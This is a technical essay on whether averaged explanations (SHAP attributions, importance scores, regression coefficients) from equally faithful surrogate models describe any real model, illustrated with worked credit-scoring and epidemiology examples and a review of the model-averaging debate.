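# Averaging Explanations Across Equally Faithful Surrogate Models

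## Surrogates, equally good models and the reasons for combining their explanations

Explanation methods in machine learning aim to show why a trained model produces its outputs. This is hard for large neural networks. A dense network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, computes its output from thousands or even billions of numerical weights, and inspecting them one by one reveals almost nothing. A common workaround is to train a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the network's outputs, and then to interpret the surrogate instead. The surrogate might be a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms.

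Several surrogates can imitate one network equally well and still explain it differently. For example, one decision tree may split on a loan applicant's income and another on savings. Analysts often combine such explanations by averaging the numbers, merging the rankings or voting on the rules. The combined explanation, or aggregate, may accurately describe one of the surrogates, a model that nobody trained, or no model at all.

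### Fidelity and tolerance

Fidelity is the closeness of a surrogate's outputs to the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the inputs. A common measure of the mismatch is the average squared difference

$$D(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

For a classifier, analysts often measure fidelity by the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give different labels, with a lower share meaning higher fidelity. The measure does not use the true outcomes, so a surrogate that copies the network's mistakes has high fidelity. The result depends heavily on which inputs are tested, because a surrogate that matches the network on ten thousand ordinary loan applications may differ from it on an application unlike any of them.

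*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea of a surrogate to any explanation of a network, including a diagram of its internal parts. A surrogate in this sense is a simpler description used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network. Its fidelity is measured by the gap between the answers obtained from it and those obtained from the network. If the chosen questions don't distinguish two surrogates, both get the same score, even when they are incompatible explanations.

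A simple model seldom matches a network exactly, so the analyst sets a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and accepts every surrogate whose mismatch is at most $\varepsilon$. A small example shows how much this lets in. Suppose a credit network computes $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is monthly bank deposits, both rescaled to average zero. (A network this simple would need no surrogate; it keeps the arithmetic short.) Income and deposits nearly coincide for most people, and the average squared difference between them is 0.01. Now consider the surrogates

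$$g_w = w\,x_1 + (2-w)\,x_2 .$$

The error of $g_w$ on one applicant is $(w-1)(x_1-x_2)$, so its mismatch is $0.01\,(w-1)^2$. With a tolerance of 0.01, every $w$ from 0 to 2 passes. These formulas range continuously from one that uses deposits alone to one that uses income alone.

### The Rashomon set

The collection of all models in a class $\mathcal{G}$ that pass the tolerance is the Rashomon set:

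$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{\,g\in\mathcal{G} : D(g)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The name "Rashomon effect" comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to statistics in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). His simplest example was linear regression with five variables picked from thirty. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He gave three such equations, two of which shared one variable, with no other overlap. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could also produce a quite different decision tree that was almost as accurate as the original.

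Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made it possible to calculate with the effect by defining a set of models. The set contains every model whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a chosen reference model, for instance a decision rule already in use in a hospital. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, measure loss relative to the best model in the class, while Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use an absolute limit, as in the formula above. The absolute form suits surrogates because zero mismatch has a clear meaning, though a limit set too low leaves the set empty. Laberge and colleagues note that computing the whole set is intractable outside linear models with squared loss. In practice, people train some number of models, keep the good ones and combine their explanations.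 As the credit example shows, the full set can be infinitely larger than the group of models they keep.

Breiman and Fisher and colleagues wrote mainly about models fitted to recorded outcomes, whereas a surrogate is fitted to the network's output. Their results largely still apply. If each recorded outcome $y_i$ is replaced with $f(x_i)$, a model's loss becomes its mismatch with the network, so any theorem that holds for arbitrary labels and uses only the inputs, the loss and the class of models also holds for surrogates. Fisher and colleagues made this substitution in a study of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not examine COMPAS directly, so they fitted models to the scores it had given 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. To draw conclusions about COMPAS from these models, they had to assume that their model class contained at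 least one model that imitated COMPAS well and relied on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS did.

Results that depend on random noise in the outcomes, or on interpreting a model as an account of causes in the world, need to be checked again after the substitution. Another difference is practical, since the owner of a network can run it on new inputs. In the credit example, one query at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ returns 1, while the income-only formula gives 2 and the deposits-only formula gives 0, so this query rules out both formulas.

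### The explanations that people combine

An attribution is a signed number for each input feature that states its contribution to one prediction. The most popular method is SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. SHAP starts from a background input $z$, drawn for instance from the training data, and switches the features over to the values of the case in question, $x$, one at a time and in random order. A feature's attribution is the average change in the model's output at the moment of its switch:

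$$\phi_i(h,x)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\pi}\bigl[h(r_{S\cup\{i\}}(z,x))-h(r_{S}(z,x))\bigr].$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\pi$ is the random order, $S$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $r_S(z,x)$ is an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. The attributions sum to the output for $x$ minus the average output over the background.

For an applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$ and a background of zeros, the credit network's attributions are 1 for income and 1 for deposits. The income-only surrogate's are 2 and 0, and the deposits-only surrogate's are 0 and 2. Each pair adds up to 2, as it must. The attributions differ because SHAP evaluates the models at the input $(1,0)$, an applicant with high income and ordinary deposits, and hardly anyone like that exists in the data on which the analyst measured fidelity. Fisher and colleagues raise the same concern about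 importance scores computed by shuffling a feature's values, because shuffling can create impossible combinations of inputs.

An importance score covers a whole data set instead of one prediction. Poiret and colleagues use the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature over all cases. Fisher and colleagues use model reliance, for which they scramble one feature between cases, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and divide the model's new loss by its old one. A score of 2 for income means that scrambling income doubles the loss, and a score of 1 means that the model does not depend on it. The ratio is undefined for a surrogate that copies the network exactly, because its loss against the network is zero. Fisher and colleagues also mention using the difference between the two losses, which avoids this problem.

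A ranking keeps only the order of such scores, for example late payments first, income second, age third. A rule is a condition with a decision, such as "refuse if there are more than two late payments and debt exceeds half of income", and a decision tree is a nested set of rules. A circuit is a small group of units inside a network, with the connections between them, that reproduces some behaviour when an experimenter switches off the rest. An example is a chain of units that detects a repeated word in a text and copies the word that followed it last time.

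### Why people combine them

The main reason for combining explanations is that retraining a model can change them. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When they compared pairs of networks on a home-equity credit data set with 23 features, using an approximate form of SHAP, the five features with the largest attributions for an applicant were the same, with the same signs, only 18% of the time. A lender that retrains its model every quarter could therefore give an applicant new reasons each time, even if neither the applicant nor the model's accuracy had changed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing attributions only between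 networks that predict the same class for the same input, so differences in attributions cannot be due to different predicted classes.

Convenience matters as well. A loan officer can act on one list of reasons and can do very little with fifty.

Averaging has also improved predictions. When Breiman compared single decision trees with forests, in which many trees vote, the test error fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer data set and from 17.1% to 6.2% on one of handwritten digits. He suggested aggregating the predictions of many competing models as "one possible fix" for their multiplicity. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) cites theoretical results that bootstrapping, which refits a model on resampled copies of the data, stabilises many learning algorithms and reduces the variance of statistics. Explanations seem to benefit too. When Ley and colleagues combined four networks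 into one model and explained the combined model, the agreement rose from 18% to 39%. On another credit data set, with a simpler explanation method, the median agreement rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for combinations of up to 20, with no loss of accuracy.

These figures show that combined models resemble one another. Averages of random draws vary less than the draws themselves, whatever they measure, so the rise in agreement is weak evidence that the averaged explanation describes any of the original networks. The comparison with noise is also imperfect, because repeated weighings of a sample each give the true weight plus an error, whereas the attributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the credit example are each exactly right about their own surrogate.

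Some of the spread between explanations comes from noise, and more data can remove that part. Poiret and colleagues found that explanations from models trained on fewer than 128 cases varied widely and gradually converged as the sample grew. In the credit example, however, even ten million more applicants would not reduce the spread as long as income and deposits keep moving together.

Applied scientists already combine explanations from several models. In *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) studied the fatty capsules that carry RNA drugs through the bloodstream and mostly end up in the liver. They collected 476 formulations from 81 published studies and described each by 808 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which also combines many trees, to predict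 whether a formulation accumulates mainly in the liver or elsewhere. The models separated the two groups about equally well on held-out data, with AUC values of 0.839, 0.866 and 0.874 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The team ranked the features within each model by mean absolute SHAP value and gave every feature the median of its three ranks.

As a check, they retrained the models on the top 20 features of the merged list. The random forest stayed at 0.866 and XGBoost fell slightly to 0.851, but logistic regression fell to 0.724. The held-out set has fewer than 100 formulations, so small differences mean little, but the drop for logistic regression is not small. The merged list worked for the two tree-based models but not for logistic regression, even though the logistic regression ranking had also gone into it. The check tests only whether the 20 features suffice for prediction, not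 whether their order is right for any model.

### What the combined explanation is about

Mehradfar and colleagues computed their list from three fitted models, but they present it as design principles for new nanoparticles, which is a claim about chemistry. An aggregate can be meant to describe the surrogates, the network they imitate, or the process that generated the data, and evidence that it describes one of these accurately may not be evidence that it describes another.

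A claim about the surrogates is the easiest to check, because the analyst has them all and can compare the aggregate with each. High fidelity is not enough to support a claim about the network, because it shows only that a surrogate closely matches the network's outputs on the chosen inputs. Attributions and importance scores depend only on outputs, so an analyst can often compute them on the network itself and compare. Circuits describe internal computation, which may differ between two networks with identical outputs. Even a correct explanation of the network may apply only to that network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a Rashomon set of networks, and that another training run could give an equally valid network with an entirely different internal decomposition.

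The most ambitious claim is about the process that generated the data. Breiman warned that conclusions from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Rudin concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that when many models fit equally well, a statistician cannot tell which of them generated the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) makes the same point about business research that explains one good model and reports the result as a finding about the data. It adds that noise in the data makes the problem worse by blurring differences in fit that might have separated the competing models.

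An experiment by Laberge and colleagues shows that a statement about feature importance can be true of a model but false of the process that generated its data. They trained five small networks on data from a function they wrote, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play exactly symmetrical roles, and explained a single prediction at a point where the two features had equal values. All five networks fitted well, with test errors between 0.47 and 0.62 against a standard deviation of 4.91 in the target. The mean model averages the five networks' outputs, and its SHAP attributions equal the average of theirs. It gave $x_2$ an attribution of 4.65 and $x_1$ an attribution of 3.90. The statement "For this prediction $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$" is true of the mean model and of four of the five networks, but false of the process, which treats the two features alike. It is also false of the fifth network,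 which had the second-lowest test error, so poor fit does not explain the difference.

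## What it means for a combined explanation to be true of a model

The five-network experiment led Laberge and colleagues to complain that methods for combining attributions leave it unclear which statements an analyst can make with confidence. Deciding which ones requires a definition of when a combined explanation is true. Three definitions are useful here, and they differ in which models they take into account.

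### Three standards

$E(g)$ denotes the explanation that a chosen method gives for a model $g$, which may be a list of weights, the attributions for one prediction, or a ranking. The analyst combines the explanations of the members $g_1,\dots,g_M$, all valid models, into an aggregate $a$.

- The aggregate is consistent if some model $h$, of any class and any fidelity, has $E(h)=a$.
- It is realisable if some valid model $g\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$ has $E(g)=a$.
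- It is representative, with stated error $\eta$, if the explanation of at least one member lies within $\eta$ of $a$. With $\eta=0$ it is exactly representative.

The examples below measure error as the largest difference in any single number.

If an aggregate is exactly representative ($\eta=0$), it is the explanation of a member. Every member is a valid model, so the aggregate is realisable. A realisable aggregate is the explanation of some model, so it is consistent. Neither implication holds in reverse. The first can fail when $\eta>0$, because an aggregate may lie very close to a member's explanation without exactly matching any valid model's explanation.

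Consistency is easy to satisfy for some kinds of explanation. An average of linear weights, for example, is always consistent, because any list of numbers is the weight list of some linear formula. Consistency matters more when an explanation has internal constraints. SHAP attributions must add up to a known total. Yes-or-no statements can contradict one another, so a majority vote may produce a set of statements that no model satisfies.

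### Two copies of one feature

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal on all the data, for example because two databases hold the same income figure. The network outputs $x_1$. The surrogates are linear formulas $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with no constant term. Where both features equal $x$, a surrogate outputs $(w_1+w_2)x$, so its mismatch with the network is

$$D=(w_1+w_2-1)^2\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average of $x^2$ over the data. With a tolerance of zero, a surrogate is faithful exactly when its weights sum to 1. The weights (1, 0), (2, −1) and (100, −99) all pass.

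Two training runs produce members with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1, so these are the weights of a faithful surrogate and the aggregate is realisable. A weight of 0.5 on $x_1$ means that raising $x_1$ alone by 1 raises the output by 0.5. But the same change raises the output by 2 in one member, lowers it by 1 in the other, and raises it by 1 in the network. The claim is therefore false of both members and the network, though it is true of a valid surrogate that neither run produced. The aggregate is representative only with a stated error of 1.5, three times the size of its weights. In all of these models, raising both features by 1 raises the output by 1.

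The average also depends on how often the runs return each member. If two out of three runs had returned (2, −1), the average would have been (1, 0), which matches the network's own weights.

Analysts who want to know how much a model relies on each feature often take absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. The members then become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their average is (1.5, 1.5). No faithful linear surrogate has these absolute weights, because its signed weights would have to sum to 1, and the only possible sums are 3, 0 and −3. The closest candidate has weights 1.5 and −1.5, and it outputs 0 for every input in the data. The aggregate is still consistent, because the formula $1.5x_1+1.5x_2$ exists, but that formula gives three times the network's output.

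A small stated error does not guarantee realisability. In the same set-up, the weights (2, −0.99) are within 0.01 of a member, but they sum to 1.01, so they fail a tolerance of zero.

How a model behaves when $x_1$ moves alone matters even though this never happens in the data, because the common form of SHAP depends on such inputs, as in the credit example. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that a model has learned little about these inputs, so its outputs there need not be relevant to real cases. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) measured how far this can distort attributions. It compared a function that ignores $x_2$ with altered versions that match it on the data, with a test error of 0. For one altered version, this form of SHAP gave $x_2$ a larger attribution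 than $x_1$ on more than half of the data points.

Another form of SHAP avoids impossible inputs by averaging the model's output over real cases that share the known features. In the two-copy example, knowing $x_1$ then reveals $x_2$, so either feature alone fixes the output. For an input where both features equal 1, and with an average output of 0 over the data, the attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for each member, for the network and for every other faithful surrogate. The average is then exactly representative. But an attribution of 0.5 no longer shows that the model uses the feature, since the network gets 0.5 for a feature that it does not use. Kumar and colleagues also show that these attributions depend on whether the analyst lists the duplicate as a separate feature. Leaving it out changes even the attribution of a third feature, although the model's outputs on the data stay the same.

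### Three copies and many mechanisms

Suppose three binary features are equal on all data, such as three credit bureaus' records of whether an applicant has ever defaulted. The network refuses the loan (output 1) when the records show a default. Each of three surrogates uses only one of the records and reproduces all the network's decisions.

An analyst explains the refusal of an applicant with input (1, 1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list the rules that single-baseline attributions like this obey. Two features that play the same role in the model and have the same values get equal attributions. A feature that the model does not use gets zero, and the attributions again add up to the change in output, which is 1 here. The three surrogates' attributions are therefore (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),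 and the average is one third for each record.

No rule that uses only one feature has that explanation, but the table shows several other models that do. The table's last two columns give each model's output after one or two bureaus correct their records.

| Model | Attributions at (1, 1, 1) | Output at (0, 1, 1) | Output at (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record only | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
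| Second record only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Third record only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| AND: refuse if all three show a default | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| OR: refuse if any shows a default | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1 |
| Majority: refuse if at least two do | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0 |
| Mean model of the three surrogates | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The equal thirds arise in different ways. When the records switch from 0 to 1 in random order, OR's output changes at the first switch, majority's at the second and AND's at the third. Each record is equally likely to be switched first, second or third, so each gets a third of the credit. In the mean model, every switch adds a third to the output.

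An applicant who wants the refusal lifted needs to know which of these models is in use, because one correction is enough under AND but all three are needed under OR. The aggregate, "one third each", fits both models, so it does not identify a mechanism.

Whether the aggregate is realisable depends on the allowed class. If the class contains only one-feature rules, the aggregate is consistent but not realisable. If it also contains rules over all three records, the aggregate is realisable in at least three ways, but it still differs from every member by two thirds on one record. An analyst could make almost any aggregate realisable by widening the class afterwards, so they have to fix the class before combining the explanations.

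Averaging causes only part of the ambiguity. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$ with three independent features that each average zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), all three get the same attribution, as they would in $x_1+x_2+x_3$. Yet setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it by 1. Attributions can therefore fail to show the mechanism of even a single known model. Averaging adds another error in the three-copy case, because every member depends on a single record but the aggregate gives credit to three records.

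Taking the median of each attribution, to limit the effect of outliers, is worse here. For each record, two of the three members give an attribution of zero, so the medians are (0, 0, 0). But attributions must add up to the change in output between the baseline and the applicant, which is 1. No model could have both these attributions and this output change, so the aggregate is not even consistent.

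### When the average is close to every member

Suppose the two-copy members had been (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), again matches neither exactly. The predicted effect of raising $x_1$ alone is now wrong by 0.01 for each member, which a loan officer would never notice. An error this small is harmless when describing how large the weights are, but it can still matter when ranking them, because the two members disagree about which feature has the larger weight.

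The same pattern appears in Li (2026), *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, which simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features and trained five models of different types on them. The models' average importance scores, in credit-score points, are 30.9 for length of credit history, 37.5 for recent inquiries, 23.2 for delinquencies and 23.4 for credit utilisation. The closest model, a small neural network, has 30.5, 36.5, 23.4 and 23.8, so the average is representative with a stated error of 1 point. The average is probably also realisable under any reasonable tolerance, because a linear formula with exactly the four averaged importance scores predicts the true credit score with a root-mean-square error of about 2 points, whereas credit scores have a standard deviation of about 69.

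In all five models, inquiries matter most and history comes second. Three models rank utilisation and delinquencies in one order and two in the other, and the averages for those two features differ by about 0.1. An analyst could safely report the sizes and the first two places, but would have no basis for saying which feature comes third.

*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages partial dependence profiles over sets of well-performing models. A partial dependence profile is a curve that shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. On a data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, the averaged curve for surface area stays close to the best model's curve over most of the range, and 90% of the best model's curve lies inside the interval around the average. Here the average is nearly the explanation of one specific model, the best one.

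*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) uses a measure close to the representative standard for lists of features. The measure is the largest share of the reported list that appears in any one member's own list of the same length. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying the data split and how strongly training shrank the weights. Simulated analysts each averaged the explanations of 100 of these models and reported the top 50 genes. On average, the closest member's own top 50 contained 41 of the reported genes, or 42 when SHAP supplied the attributions.

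The other nine genes came from elsewhere, so the match is less close than it looks. Strongly and weakly shrunk models favour different genes, and 43 of the 50 simulated analysts reported a list that covered both groups of genes better than any model they had averaged. A few models outside an analyst's sample did cover both groups that well. In a second study, Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow for predicting resistance to radiation therapy and refitted it on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. The closest refit's list contained only 23 of the 50 reported genes, and no gene appeared in all 20 lists. Both figures are lenient because the measure ignores the order of the genes and the size of their attributions.

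Models' explanations can be similar on average even when a few differ sharply. Bensmail also trained deep networks that differed only in their random seed, and the similarity between their SHAP explanations averaged 0.86 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). Yet in 95 of 100 data splits, at least one pair of explanations pointed in opposing directions. Bensmail cautions that some of these reversals may come from the way SHAP explains a network's raw score for one class. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees, agreed much more closely in the same test, with no pair below 0.89, so an average describes every one of those models well. Before claiming that an average describes every model, an analyst has to check the model whose explanation is farthest from it.

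### The objection that an aggregate only summarises

A defender of averaging can reply that these standards require something no average provides. A combined explanation summarises a set of models. The average household size in a town may be 2.3 people, and nobody calls that figure false just because no household has 2.3 people.

This is correct as long as the claim is about the set of surrogates. In the two-copy example, it is true that "the average weight on $x_1$ across these two surrogates is 0.5." But "raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by 0.5" describes how a model behaves, so there must be a model it is true of. The mean model would qualify if the analyst built it, checked its fidelity and presented it as the thing explained. Bensmail notes that the usual gene-panel workflow includes none of these steps.

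A summary must also specify which set of models it covers and how they were selected. The two-copy example has infinitely many faithful surrogates, one for each pair of weights that sum to 1, so their average is undefined until someone decides how often to count each pair. In practice, the training settings determine this. Bensmail had the simulated analysts average over each of two ranges of shrinkage settings, using the same data splits. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points between the ranges. After the genes that all settings favour were removed, the two ranges' lists of ten genes for follow-up shared only 2.4 genes on average, although each list correctly summarised its own set of models.

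A claim about a combined explanation should also include the spread across the surrogate models. An average of (0.5, 0.5) can come from two models that both have those weights, or from one with weights (2, −1) and another with (−1, 2), and readers can't tell which from the average alone. Reporting a range beside it is one remedy. Bensmail accepts averaging when the models share one explanation, and otherwise faults the failure to disclose the averaging rather than the averaging itself.

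Some defenders of averaging want the combined explanation to estimate the process that generated the data. Li aggregates a set of explanations for this reason, and judges an explanation by how close it is to the true relationship between features and outcomes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* tests the idea by averaging attributions over the ten best models from different families, all within 3 percentage points of the top accuracy, and scoring the result against the data-generating process. Such an estimate need not match any model, but it has to be close to that process.

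In Li's simulation, the averaged scores are closer to the true ones than those of the best single model, with total errors over the four features of 2.7 and 3.6 points. With squared errors, the two do equally well. The features are independent, so a model cannot shift weight from one to another without losing accuracy, and the remaining errors partly cancel in the average. In the two-copy example, the target is the network, which has weights (1, 0), and surrogates with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) fit the data equally well. If training produces these two equally often, the average settles at (0.5, 0.5) however many surrogates the analyst adds.

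## Whether the averaged numbers measure the same thing in each model

Averaging numbers makes sense only if they measure the same quantity. The mean of a Celsius temperature and a Fahrenheit temperature, for example, is meaningless. A mismatch is usually harder to notice in explanations, because numbers from different surrogates can measure different things under the same label, such as "weight on income" or "feature 12". Statisticians have argued since at least 1999 over whether this happens to the coefficients of linear regressions, and much of their argument applies to surrogates.

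### What a coefficient holds fixed

A coefficient in a linear regression is the difference in the model's output between two cases that differ by one unit in one feature and are equal in all the model's other features. Adding or removing another feature therefore changes the comparison. *An even more compact defense of coefficient model averaging* (2018) discusses a textbook example about the contraceptive pill and blood pressure. Women who take the pill are younger on average, and blood pressure rises with age. Some invented figures show the effect:

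| | Takes the pill | Does not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 40 women, blood pressure 114 | 10 women, blood pressure 110 |
| Aged 45 | 10 women, blood pressure 124 | 40 women, blood pressure 120 |

Average blood pressure is 116 among the women who take the pill and 118 among the rest, so a regression with the pill as its only feature gives it a coefficient of −2. If the regression also includes age, the pill's coefficient is +4, the difference between women of the same age. In general,

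$$b_{\text{short}} = b_{\text{long}} + c\,d ,$$

where $c$ is the coefficient of the omitted feature and $d$ is the difference in that feature that goes with a one-unit difference in the first. Here each year of age adds 0.5 and pill users are 12 years younger on average, so $4 + 0.5\times(-12) = -2$.

Both coefficients are correct. One compares pill users with non-users as they are, and the other compares users with non-users of the same age. Their average, +1, corresponds to neither comparison. Real readings are noisy, and in a small sample the two regressions may predict about equally well. Analysts tend to average in that situation.

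### Cade's objection and his remedy

Many ecologists fit regressions with different subsets of features and weight each one by its AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They then average each feature's coefficient over the models that contain it. Cade (2015), in *Model averaging and muddled multimodel inferences*, argued that the result has no interpretation when the features are correlated. A standard theorem gives the coefficient of $x_1$ as

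$$\beta_1=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde x_1,\,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde x_1)},$$

where $\tilde x_1$ is the part of $x_1$ that the model's other features do not predict linearly. The denominator changes with the other features, so in Cade's view a "unit change" in $x_1$ is a different thing in each model.

His first example uses 20 students' first-year college grades, which advocates of model averaging had already analysed. The features are two scores from the SAT, an American admissions test, and high-school grades in maths and English. The coefficient for the English grade is 0.779 when the model has no other features and 0.011 when it includes both SAT scores. The coefficient for the SAT maths score varies less across the models, from 0.0020 to 0.0032 college grade points per SAT point. But the score's partial standard deviation, which measures the spread of $\tilde x_1$, ranges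 from 112 to 166 SAT points.

Cade proposed multiplying each coefficient by its feature's partial standard deviation before averaging. This raises the averaged SAT maths coefficient by 23%, from 0.0024 to 0.0029, once it is converted back to the scale of the model with all four features. The other three coefficients barely change. He added that the rescaled coefficients should form a single cluster and that each must make sense alone. The second condition excludes most models with interactions or squared terms.

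The remedy has limits even in simple cases. In the pill example, the partial standard deviation is 0.5 without age and 0.4 with it, so the coefficients become −1 and +1.6. They still have opposite signs because multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. The rescaled unit also varies between models, with one partial standard deviation of SAT maths equal to 112 points in one and 166 in another.

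Cade's second example is a study of the greater sage-grouse. Rice and colleagues predicted the number of radio-tracked locations in each square kilometre of north-western Colorado from the shares of land under 12 types of cover, and averaged the coefficients over as many as 2,049 models. The shares add up to one, so one type can grow only if another shrinks. When Cade simulated similar data, even the rescaled coefficients fell into separate clusters, and he concluded that their average was uninformative.

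Rice and colleagues also scored each cover type's importance by adding up the AIC weights of the models that contained it. Sagebrush got the maximum of 1.0 because they had included it in every model. When Cade instead divided the averaged coefficients by their standard errors, sagebrush ranked below four other types.

Banner and Higgs (2017), in *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients*, attribute part of the problem to notation. In their data on 96 mammal species, brain weight, body size and length of gestation are correlated. The slope of brain weight on gestation across all species is a different parameter from the slope among species of similar size, yet analysts usually write $\beta_1$ for both. Banner and Higgs say the two have the same interpretation only when the features are uncorrelated, which is rare outside designed experiments. Predictions mean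 the same thing in every model, so averaging them avoids this problem. In a linear model, averaging the coefficients is a shortcut to the averaged prediction, and Banner and Higgs suspect that this is why analysts began interpreting averaged coefficients.

They also point out that analysts often overlook a choice about models that omit a feature. The analyst can count the feature's coefficient as zero in those models or leave them out of the average. Suppose one model omits the pill and has a weight of 0.34, while two others give it coefficients of 4 and −2 and have weights of 0.33 each. The average coefficient is 0.66 if the zero is included and 1 if the first model is left out. Bayesian averaging normally includes the zero, and a common AIC-based method does not.

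### Two replies

Walker, in *A Defense of Model Averaging* (2017), replied that the coefficients do share a meaning if the analyst wants to estimate causal effects and assumes a causal model. On this view the pill has one direct effect on blood pressure. Both −2 and +4 estimate that effect, each biased by whatever its regression leaves out, so their average estimates it too. In Walker's simulations, averaged coefficients did better than those of the full model or a single selected model as the correlation between features grew.

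The average can be inaccurate even when every model's coefficient is meant to estimate the same effect. If the true effect in the pill example is +4, the average is off by 3, while the regression with age is exactly right. Averaging can still be more accurate in small samples, where strongly correlated features make the full model's coefficients erratic and the steadier estimate can make up for some added bias.

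Tyre, in *Does model averaging make sense?*, rejects Cade's claim about units. A coefficient is in units of the outcome per unit of the feature, whatever else is in the model, and both pill coefficients are indeed differences in blood pressure between taking the pill and not taking it. Tyre agrees with Cade that averaged coefficients should not be used for predictions from nonlinear models, and that averaging the predictions themselves is safe. To test the averaged coefficients, he reran Cade's sage-grouse simulation, which has two habitat types ($x_1$, $x_2$) and two types that the birds avoid ($x_3$, $x_4$). The three models with the largest weights had these coefficients for the logarithm of the expected count:

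| Constant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | AIC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.17 | 6.76 | 15.2 | – | – | 0.271 |
| 0.54 | – | 8.4 | −6.9 | −6.7 | 0.267 |
| 8.88 | −8.42 | – | −15.2 | −15.3 | 0.160 |

Tyre's averaged coefficient for $x_1$ was 1.6, with a 95% interval from −9.8 to 13.1, which contains the true value, 6.3. He thinks the wide interval correctly reflects how little information the data hold about habitat selection.

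The table instead supports reading the first and third models as one function written in two ways. The four shares add up to nearly one, so $x_2$ is roughly $1-x_1-x_3-x_4$. Substituting this into the first model gives a constant of 9.03 and coefficients of −8.44, −15.2 and −15.2, almost exactly the third model. The count rises with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed, because there is less avoided land, and falls with $x_1$ when $x_3$ and $x_4$ are fixed, because there is less of the better habitat. Both models predict both changes, so much of the interval's width comes from combining coefficients that measure different changes.

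Which side is right depends on the aim. If the aim is to describe how an outcome varies with a feature among otherwise similar cases, Cade is right, as are Banner and Higgs, that the average combines numbers that measure different things. Walker's reply holds for estimating one causal effect, provided that the analyst can defend the causal model and the feature can change without the others changing. Tyre's wide interval is a valid warning when estimating a causal effect, but it doesn't show whether the data are weak or the coefficients measure different things.

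In the credit example, the network adds income and deposits. A surrogate that uses income alone gives it a weight of about 2, which is the effect of income when deposits rise with it. A surrogate that uses both features can give income a weight of 1, which is the effect of income alone. The average, 1.5, measures neither effect. With surrogates, the exact counterpart of Walker's causal effect is the change in the network's output when income alone rises, and an analyst can find it directly by running the network twice.

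### Separate scales and separate baselines

Software often rescales importance scores within each model, for instance by dividing by the largest. Suppose one surrogate gives income a score of 10 and age 5, and another gives income 1 and age 2. The raw averages are 5.5 for income and 3.5 for age, so income leads. After dividing by each model's largest score, the scores are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and both features average 0.75. The raw average gives more influence to models with large scores, while the rescaled average measures a feature's importance relative to the others in each model.

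Even the order of dividing and averaging changes the result. Cade divided each model's student-grade coefficients by the strongest one in that model and then averaged across models, which gave relative importances of 1.00, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.14. Averaging first and then dividing gave 1.00, 0.51, 0.42 and 0.10.

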